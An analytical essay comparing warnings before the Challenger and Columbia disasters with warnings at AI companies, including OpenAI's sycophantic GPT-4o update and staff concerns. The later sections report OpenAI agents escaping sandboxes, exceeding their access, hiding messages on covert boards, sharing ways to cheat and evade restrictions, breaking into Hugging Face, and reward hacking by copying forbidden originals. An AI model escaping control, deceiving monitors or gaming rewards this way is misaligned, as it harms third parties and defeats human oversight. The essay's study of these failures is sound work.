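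The customer's displeasure clearly prompted the reversal, but the testimony can't establish that the managers knew they were trading safety for schedule. Vaughan thought schedule pressure had shaped what everyone regarded as acceptable long before that night. If the managers knowingly gave way, a company needs people who can resist a customer. But if they sincerely believed the launch was acceptable, honest and brave managers could have made the same decision, and the company has to change what it accepts as a reason to stop.

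### Did the engineers already have the evidence?

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the charts. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that Thiokol's engineers had the evidence to stop the launch and presented it so badly that nobody could see it. None of their 13 charts set temperature against damage, and between them the charts gave the temperatures of only two of the 24 earlier flights. The flights without any damage were missing, although they are what reveals the pattern. The Rogers Commission made the comparison after the accident:

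| Temperature of the rings at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

The four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.3%. According to the commission, the managers looked only at the seven damaged flights, which took place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear trend.

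Robison and colleagues, who include Boisjoly, reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn this chart. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures along with a long list of other data, but he received none of it. Air temperature alone wouldn't have been enough. On the January 1985 flight the air was 64°F, but the rings were 11 degrees colder because the shuttle had stood outside through a cold spell.

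They also say that Tufte misunderstood the danger. His graph scores each flight for total damage, adding erosion and blow-by together, but the engineers were alarmed by gas reaching the second ring, because there was no other seal behind it. They accuse him of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, and of dismissing the ground firings, which in some ways strained the joints more than a launch did. But the ground firings also weaken the engineers' case that cold was dangerous, since those joints had held below 53°F.

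Tufte is right that the charts lacked the most informative comparison, and Robison and colleagues concede that the presentation could have been better. The flight record looks alarming despite the objection about mixed temperatures, because the commission describes its own figures as ring temperatures and they show the same pattern. But Robison and colleagues have the better case about what the engineers knew, though it rests partly on the memory of a man defending his own conduct. The information existed, or someone could have calculated it, but the people who needed it didn't have it. The tester with two odd runs is in the same position when another team holds the logs.

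Neither side can show what a better chart would have done. Tufte thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing one. The software designer Tog, in *From Tog on Software Design*, goes further and imagines the chart passing from manager to manager and removing all doubt. But somebody would have had to pass it on, and Aldrich and Moore didn't even hear that there had been an argument.

### Columbia: pictures nobody took

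The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam. The original design rules didn't allow the tank to shed debris, because the heat shield was so delicate that a thumbnail could mark parts of it. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. As shuttles kept landing safely, staff began to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. Large pieces had come off one spot, the left bipod ramp, on at least six earlier flights. NASA kept flying after the latest of these, in October 2002.

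About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece from that ramp struck the left wing. According to NASA (2011), it was 21 to 27 inches long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't see what it had done to the wing. They wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which military cameras might have been able to take. The board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the part of its report reprinted by Spaceflight Now.

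The requests lapsed partly because engineers sent them through colleagues and engineering managers, not through the mission's chain of command. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that someone was seeking images, she tried to find out who required them. She found no official requirement, and the request to the Defense Department was withdrawn. She hadn't spoken to the engineers who were analysing the impact. Managers already believed that foam couldn't seriously damage the shuttle, and that nothing could be done in orbit if it did.

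The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. That required evidence of serious damage to the wing, but they needed the pictures to find out whether there was any. The board concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand 17 years earlier, when Boisjoly wanted to postpone a launch. Columbia's engineers were asking only for pictures, and a check that takes little effort ought to need much weaker evidence than an expensive delay.

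One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. He had already spoken up without success, so he would count both as someone who raised concerns and as someone who withheld them.

Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer of images, and that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome. But the board's final report describes a possible rescue and a possible repair, both of which would have depended on finding the damage early.

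### NASA's procedure for formal dissent

After Columbia, NASA gave its staff a formal way to contest decisions, known as the dissenting opinion process in its handbook for project managers (NASA, 2014). Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal review.

1. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
2. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it. In an urgent case, the two sides can present their views in person.
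3. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal further up, as far as the head of NASA.

If Thiokol's engineers had been able to use this in 1986, the dispute would have reached Aldrich and Moore would have been alerted, so it addresses the failure to pass a concern on. It also separates facts from judgement, so a manager can see that two people agree about the black grease but disagree about how much it matters.

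The dissent process does less to ease the burden of proof. A dissent needs a sound rationale, which is a lower standard than proof, but the manager who reviews it can still ask for numbers nobody has. An engineer must also be willing to start the process after losing an argument with their own bosses. At that point, Boisjoly believed he had done all he could, and Rocha couldn't bring himself to send an email.

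### The doubts that came to nothing

Both investigations started with a disaster and worked backwards to the people who had warned of it. That makes the warnings look clearer than they were, and it leaves out warnings about things that never went wrong.

The Rogers Commission's record describes a warning about ice on the morning of the Challenger launch. Thick ice covered parts of the launch tower, and Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, feared that pieces might strike the heat shield. The head of its shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to fly. His representative recalled telling NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". That statement means no when a contractor has to prove safety, but Arnold Aldrich, NASA's shuttle program manager, took it as a reservation about a small, unmeasured risk. He went ahead after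 his own engineers calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter.

The commission criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof of danger here too. It thought the ice made it inadvisable to launch, though it determined that the ice had nothing to do with the accident. Two contractors had raised concerns within about twelve hours, and few people would remember either concern if the joint had held. Both concerns were about conditions outside the contractors' experience, and neither included a number for the risk.

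Studying only disasters repeats the mistake of the managers who looked only at the damaged rings. Warnings preceded both accidents, but we can learn little about how often warnings are right unless someone also counts the warnings before safe flights. The Columbia board nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known cases of foam loss from the left ramp had happened on Columbia, which at first looked like a trend that NASA should have spotted. The board then realised that Columbia had carried the relevant camera more often than most of the other shuttles, and decided that this was probably the explanation. It could check because it knew how many flights of each shuttle had usable pictures, but there is no comparable record of engineers' doubts.

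Robison and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge people only by what they knew or could have known at the time. They are defending the engineers, but this standard also protects the managers, who had conflicting data and didn't know that the joint would fail. It doesn't excuse the managers for not telling Aldrich about the argument, because telling him required no foresight. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing was going to fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

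## Early warnings at AI companies, 2025–2026

The evidence about warnings inside AI companies is thinner than the evidence about Challenger, where the Rogers Commission could question engineers and managers about who had said what before the launch. Most of it comes from companies describing their own mistakes and from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously. A company may leave out what embarrasses it, and an employee who feels ignored may misjudge her managers' views. Even so, several cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show roughly how far a concern got.

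### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

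- Automated tests generally looked good.
- A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff had spent time talking to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

These testers didn't name sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically, and the safety tests mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could do.

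OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because trial users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

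Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers' vibe checks. The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. People often like a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy can help a model do well in a trial. Suppose the testers' remarks had left a 10% chance that the update was sycophantic. If a sound update has an 80% chance of pleasing the trial users and a sycophantic one has a 90% chance, a good trial raises the 10% to about 11%. A manager who assumed that a good trial was ten times as likely with a sound update as with a sycophantic one would have lowered it to about 1%.

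OpenAI's trials also shared a bias with its training. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it suspects contributed to the sycophancy. It also used ratings of the same kind, among other measures, to judge trials.

The managers did have some grounds for going ahead, though. No one could know from "slightly off" what to look for, and testers may say it about many updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the previous year, so its staff had few cases to compare. It hasn't said how many testers were uneasy, how strongly they put it, whether any of them asked for a delay, or who made the decision. Unlike a shuttle launch, the release could also be reversed, which made a mistake less serious. But an unnecessary delay would also have done little harm. OpenAI could have kept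 the trial small for another week while someone read the replies that had bothered the testers.

The testers reported their impression without waiting for proof. It reached the people who decided on the release, but they gave more weight to the numbers.

### Eight weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure

In a technical report in August 2026, OpenAI described the events leading up to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what the agents can reach. One of the few things they could reach was an internal store of software packages. In May, agents began leaving notes there for other agents, who found them and replied, turning the store into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way through the store to the internet.

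People at OpenAI came across parts of this several times:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI hasn't said |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability; they also found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
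| 5–6 July | The store had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it with fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that someone had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

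The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July, eight weeks after the first observation in the table. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

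### What happened to the May observation

OpenAI devotes one sentence to the late-May observation. Around the time agents first got out through the store, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Both were main elements of the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later.

The public record doesn't show why the observation went no further, so it doesn't prove that anyone was reluctant to report it. OpenAI hasn't said which team it was, whether its members thought they had found a problem, or whom they told. At least four explanations fit what is known:

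- They took it for a quirk of one training run, and it never occurred to them that it might be dangerous.
- They were worried, but wanted to understand it before they told anyone.
- They told a manager or another team, who didn't pass it on.
- They told someone who could have stopped the work, and that person decided it could wait.

Only the second of these involves employees staying silent. Each would leave different evidence. The second might appear in a log of further tests, the third in an unanswered message, and the fourth in a note from a meeting. OpenAI may have such records, but it hasn't published them.

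The outside review doesn't help distinguish between the four explanations either. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work. They concentrated on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside their scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers would need that reasoning to tell the explanations apart. OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

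### An alert that people read

The people who looked into the 27 June alert traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The responders also seem to have had incomplete information. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the evening before, but OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of that only on 5 July.

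The advice is hard to defend with the threshold formula, even given only what the staff knew at the time. Pausing the test would have lost some time and computing, and they could have restarted it the next morning, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause. However, the on-call staff may have been handling dozens of similar alerts, and if nearly all of them had been harmless, this one would have looked less remarkable. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts there were or how many were harmless.

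Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has acknowledged a failure at the same step, saying that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives. A training environment consists of the task, tools and scoring a model practises with. A faulty one can do lasting damage because training rewards whatever scores well. OpenAI describes an agent in its own training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to access the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made that kind of cheating more likely.

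Anthropic's admission doesn't by itself show whether its reviewers were careless. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flags, of which 10 are real, and judge 90% of each kind correctly. They forward 9 real problems and 99 false ones, and only one of the 892 flags they dismiss is real. Their employer would still have to say that they had wrongly dismissed a real problem. A lazy reviewer who dismissed all 1,000 flags would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the good reviewers. To judge Anthropic's reviewers, an outsider would need to know how many real problems they caught as well as how many they missed.

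The comparison also shows why reviewers can become overconfident. A reviewer who has dismissed 500 flags without hearing of any consequences cannot tell whether she was right every time or nobody has found her mistakes yet.

### What the leaders didn't know

OpenAI responded much more forcefully on 5 July, after the store crashed. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and closed the weaknesses they had found. They also told JFrog, which makes the software. As a response to a security hole, this was quick and fairly thorough.

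But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at that time about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and the team in May had seen an agent using it. This was a failure to pass information on, although OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether nobody told the leaders or whether somebody mentioned the board in a report and they missed its importance.

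It mattered because the software had a hole, and the agents were also looking for holes and telling each other about them. OpenAI repaired the hole it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board, this time by hiding messages in folder names.

The delay may also have made the agents' behavior worse. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while the first message board was open. OpenAI later searched the records of one of its training runs and found that, as training went on, agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch and had shared information in more serious ways. It thinks training had reinforced these habits. The earlier calculations about waiting for better evidence were based on a fault that does damage at a steady rate. This fault was probably growing, so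 each week of delay did more harm than the one before.

OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. Other agents triggered the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems in an unrelated incident. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Once OpenAI suspected the connection, it acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the research model. It had also been able to halt work quickly in June, at least for a single test.

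The company has since claimed that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. According to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company's new monitors raised an alarm in a simulation about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, that would have been more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company did this reconstruction itself and that no independent check has been published. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In June, the test continued even though a person had read an alarm two weeks before the break-in.

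### Employees who wrote to executives

Some employees had worried about monitoring well before July. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in The New York Times in September 2026, describes emails that two of them sent to top executives months before the attack. The two employees thought OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

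The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than a recollection. But they don't name the executives, date the exchange or quote any of the emails at length. Longer excerpts might show that the executives also gave other reasons, or thought existing safeguards were enough. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said that it recognised "a need to move faster". The article includes no denial of the email exchange. The New York Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

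The two employees were warning about a missing safeguard. They apparently hadn't caught an agent escaping, and could hardly have been expected to without the better monitoring they were asking for. Columbia's engineers similarly needed evidence of damage to get the pictures that would have shown it. A manager can judge such a concern before an accident by asking what the company would see if an agent escaped. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged that the July tests ran without its monitors for misbehaviour. The emails were about the same kind of gap in monitoring, though nobody has shown that they were about those particular tests.

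OpenAI employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, contains a longer list of warnings. Five people said staff had raised security concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members later that year.

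These warnings were mostly about foreign governments and other outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, and they did not clearly predict agents breaking out. But one is relevant to the events of July. Three people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always tested. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

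### Outsiders who brought proof

A lack of hard evidence may not be the only obstacle. Two groups of outside security researchers told The New York Times that they had such evidence and still did not get a quick hearing.

In July 2026, researchers at the company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had a working attack that could get into its systems. OpenAI at first objected to their methods, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

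In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose all of a user's private chats to an attacker who had compromised the user's device. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, said the report sat in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. The company says it acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers raised. That is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account, unless the company is counting from when the right engineers learned of the flaw.

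Companies receive many bug reports from strangers, some of them worthless, so two cases reveal little about how OpenAI usually handles such reports. But they show that a report with proof can get stuck in a queue as easily as a report of a suspicion. Wardle got past the queue because he knew people inside the company. A junior employee who doesn't know anyone on the responsible team would have a harder time doing the same.

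### Messages on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving each other messages on the open internet. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, published on 4 September 2026, describes more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From May, agents used its pages to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they did.

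A moderator of the site was probably among the first people to notice the pages, and began deleting them in June. The agents responded by making backup copies. There is no report that the moderator contacted OpenAI, and someone cleaning up a quiet programming site had little reason to suspect where the messages came from. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

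Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the article and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The researchers had found visits to the site from OpenAI. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) adds that the agents' activity had lasted about two months when it stopped abruptly after such visits. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, noticing the agents led to effective action, which can't be said of the May observation. The visits don't show who these employees were or whom they told.

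What happened next is in dispute. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity that included the wiki, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Citing Reuters, Nolan makes the stronger claim that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. That claim deserves less weight than the other two accounts because it doesn't appear in the version of the Reuters article that NDTV published.

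The day after the article appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes a statement in which the company said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI didn't say when it had found out. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but didn't say when. The timing matters because EU law requires such companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

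OpenAI also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and therefore didn't belong in the report on that attack. This may well be right about the cause, since the agents didn't need the wiki to get into Hugging Face. But the wiki and the package store were both evidence on whether OpenAI's models tended to set up secret message boards, and because they were in different places, a quirk of one system is less likely to explain both. An investigation that treats every incident as separate will miss this kind of evidence. According to Reuters, people have often attributed such behaviour to hacking tests, in which agents are supposed to attack things. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London who looked at the findings, said they suggest that the behaviour may not be confined to those tests.

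Keeping the incident from the public is also a different decision from refusing to widen the investigation, since a company can investigate thoroughly in private. If the four sources are right, the investigators had already spoken up but lost the argument over what to examine.

### Where each concern stopped

Concerns can fail because nobody voices them, nobody passes them on, somebody dismisses them at triage, or the person in charge overrules them. Sorting cases into these four groups takes some judgement, and further documents could change the result.

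| Concern | Where it stopped | What could change this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | Overruled | Notes showing that the testers themselves were content to launch |
| The observation in late May | Unknown | Any message from the team that saw it |
| The alert on 27 June | Dismissed at triage | Evidence that on-call staff asked a senior manager, who made the decision |
| The message board, by 5–6 July | Not passed on | An earlier report to the leaders that mentioned it |
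| The two employees' emails | Overruled | The full exchange, if it shows that executives took other precautions |
| The request for a wider investigation | Overruled, according to four anonymous sources | Records of who asked for what, and who refused |
| Anthropic's flagged environments | Dismissed at triage | The flags themselves and the reviewers' notes |

The table contains no documented case of someone staying silent, but this can't show that AI companies' only trouble is listening to the people who speak up. Silence is hard to document because a tester who keeps an odd result to herself usually leaves no email, no alert and no colleague who remembers a warning. If twenty other people at OpenAI had seen strange notes in the package store in May and said nothing, the company's timeline would look the same.

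As with the shuttle accidents, nearly all of these concerns became public because something went wrong afterwards. Nobody outside the companies knows how many testers said an update seemed slightly off before a harmless release, or how many employees asked for more monitoring of tests in which nothing went wrong.

Still, in every row but the second, someone had raised the concern with a colleague or a reviewer had looked at the flag. The people raising concerns needed whoever received the warning to act on less than proof. Encouraging them to speak sooner would have done little, since the testers spoke before the launch and the employees wrote months before the attack.

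TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has sued OpenAI. He argues that the break-in was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but what the company knew is central to his argument, so the case could reveal messages showing what happened to the warnings in May and June.

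### Two concerns that OpenAI acted on

OpenAI has also responded quickly to some warnings. In September 2026, a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. According to ANI, monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The New York Times reports that the company decided later that month not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

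The first of these is less reassuring than the 15 minutes suggest, because OpenAI later searched its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. The second, a release delayed because staff were worried, is closer to what the two employees had wanted months before. The newspaper doesn't say how much evidence the researchers had, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had lowered its standard of proof or the researchers had met the old one. The researchers also had an advantage over the earlier employees, because after July nobody at OpenAI could say that an agent breaking out of a test was only a theoretical risk.

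## Careers and legal protection after speaking up

Someone who fears that speaking up will damage her career can find many alarming stories but very few statistics. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the closest thing to a count. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, going through interviews and press reports.

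| What happened to the whistleblower | People, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 17–20 | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 8–11 | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 6–9 | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 13–17 | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 7–12 | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 5–9 | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because the sources have gaps. The low figure counts only the cases known to have had that outcome, and the high figure adds every unclear case. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, so even if these 30 whistleblowers were typical, the true share whose careers suffer could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

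At least 27 of the 30 were employees of the organisation they reported. Erin Brockovich, Beri and Baker's example of a career that benefited, was one of the outsiders and so had no job at the company to lose. She received $2.5 million after her case against a Californian energy company.

At least 90% of these people also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which is much more than a weak signal, and Beri and Baker describe all the cases as successful. More than half suffered retaliation anyway. Waiting for proof reduces an engineer's risk of embarrassment, but it does little to protect her if her employer also punishes people who are right. In the threshold formula, suppose she values the credit for a correct report at 1 unit and counts losing her career as a loss of 50. If a correct report carries a 3% chance of that loss, her expected loss is 1.5 units, which is more than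 the credit, so no amount of evidence would make reporting worthwhile for her personally.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked US government secrets, later lost it. Beri and Baker think the proportion who seek anonymity is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because a story with a named hero is more likely to become famous.

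### What a list of famous cases leaves out

Publicity also skews the career figures. A dismissal or a death threat helps make a case newsworthy, so people who suffered are more likely to be on the lists than people whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem. In a made-up example, 1,000 employees raise concerns inside their companies. Twenty of the disputes become public, and half of those 20 people suffer for it. The lists would leave out the other 980 people, whose disputes stay private.

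| Share of private reporters who suffer | Share of all 1,000 who suffer | Share among the public cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% |

A study of only the public cases would find 50% either way. The lists can also miss harm. They won't include a junior tester whose manager quietly stops inviting her to meetings, or most people whose reports failed, who may have fared worse than those who succeeded. So the risk from making an ordinary internal report is probably well below 43%, but this sample can't show how far below.

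Half of the 30 took their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually reported outside it. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where telling an outsider can be a crime. Messaging one's own safety team is a much smaller step. The study also has no comparison group of colleagues who kept quiet, some of whom will have lost their jobs for other reasons.

A better estimate would come from tracking everyone who used a company's internal channel for, say, two years afterward, and comparing their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. AI companies have the data to do this.

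### AI workers who gave their names, and those who didn't

AIWI, the Berlin group that supports insiders at AI companies, has collected cases closer to the subject. It reviewed more than 70 and published six with named whistleblowers:

- Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it.
- Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from its products.
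- Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China.
- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.
- Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures.
- Timnit Gebru clashed with Google's management over a research paper on the risks of AI. Google said that she had resigned, and she says that it dismissed her.

All six people tried internal channels first. Three have since founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the same company. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI says some change at the company followed in every case, which is unsurprising in a set of well-known cases, but AIWI didn't ask the companies for their accounts. Several of the disputes had little to do with how an AI system behaves, and none of the six seems to have been waiting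 to find out whether a problem was real.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 more cases in which people spoke to journalists anonymously, all between March 2025 and February 2026. Seven are about OpenAI and six about xAI. The most relevant is from April 2025, when eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days. However, AIWI defines a safety concern loosely, and its list includes slow progress on OpenAI's data centres and the departure of half of xAI's founders.

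AIWI found more anonymous cases in one year than named ones in almost a decade. That may reflect growing fear, or more reporters covering AI. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about careers from the anonymous cases, because they can't follow people they can't identify.

Anonymity has limits inside a company too. According to one of the 16 cases, which rests mainly on a single unnamed source, OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents. It then compared them with news articles to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. This kind of search works best when few people have the information. A complaint about shorter testing could come from dozens of employees, but if only one tester has read a particular transcript, an anonymous report about it practically identifies her.

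### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. By AIWI's account, Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, when he refused. Such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that AIWI cites.

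After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and wouldn't. He called the clause an embarrassment and said he hadn't known about it. OpenAI told former employees it was releasing most of them from the promise. AIWI notes that only five had publicly confirmed their release, though others may have been released without saying so publicly.

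That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
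- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids the largest AI developers from using contracts to block certain reports to the authorities, and requires some of them to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't create a general right to criticise an employer in public, so a promise not to disparage the company could still stop someone from talking to a newspaper. AIWI says in one part of its account that Kokotajlo's case influenced the law, and in another that the direct link is unknown. The second statement is safer because several groups were pressing for whistleblower protection at the time.

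### A dismissal with two explanations

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher whose memo had warned that the company was vulnerable to Chinese spies. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. Two months later, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of just giving him a warning.

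OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The company had a legitimate interest in stopping employees from sending internal documents to outsiders, but the two sides disagree about whether this document was sensitive. Notes from his dismissal meeting might settle the dispute, but neither side has published any.

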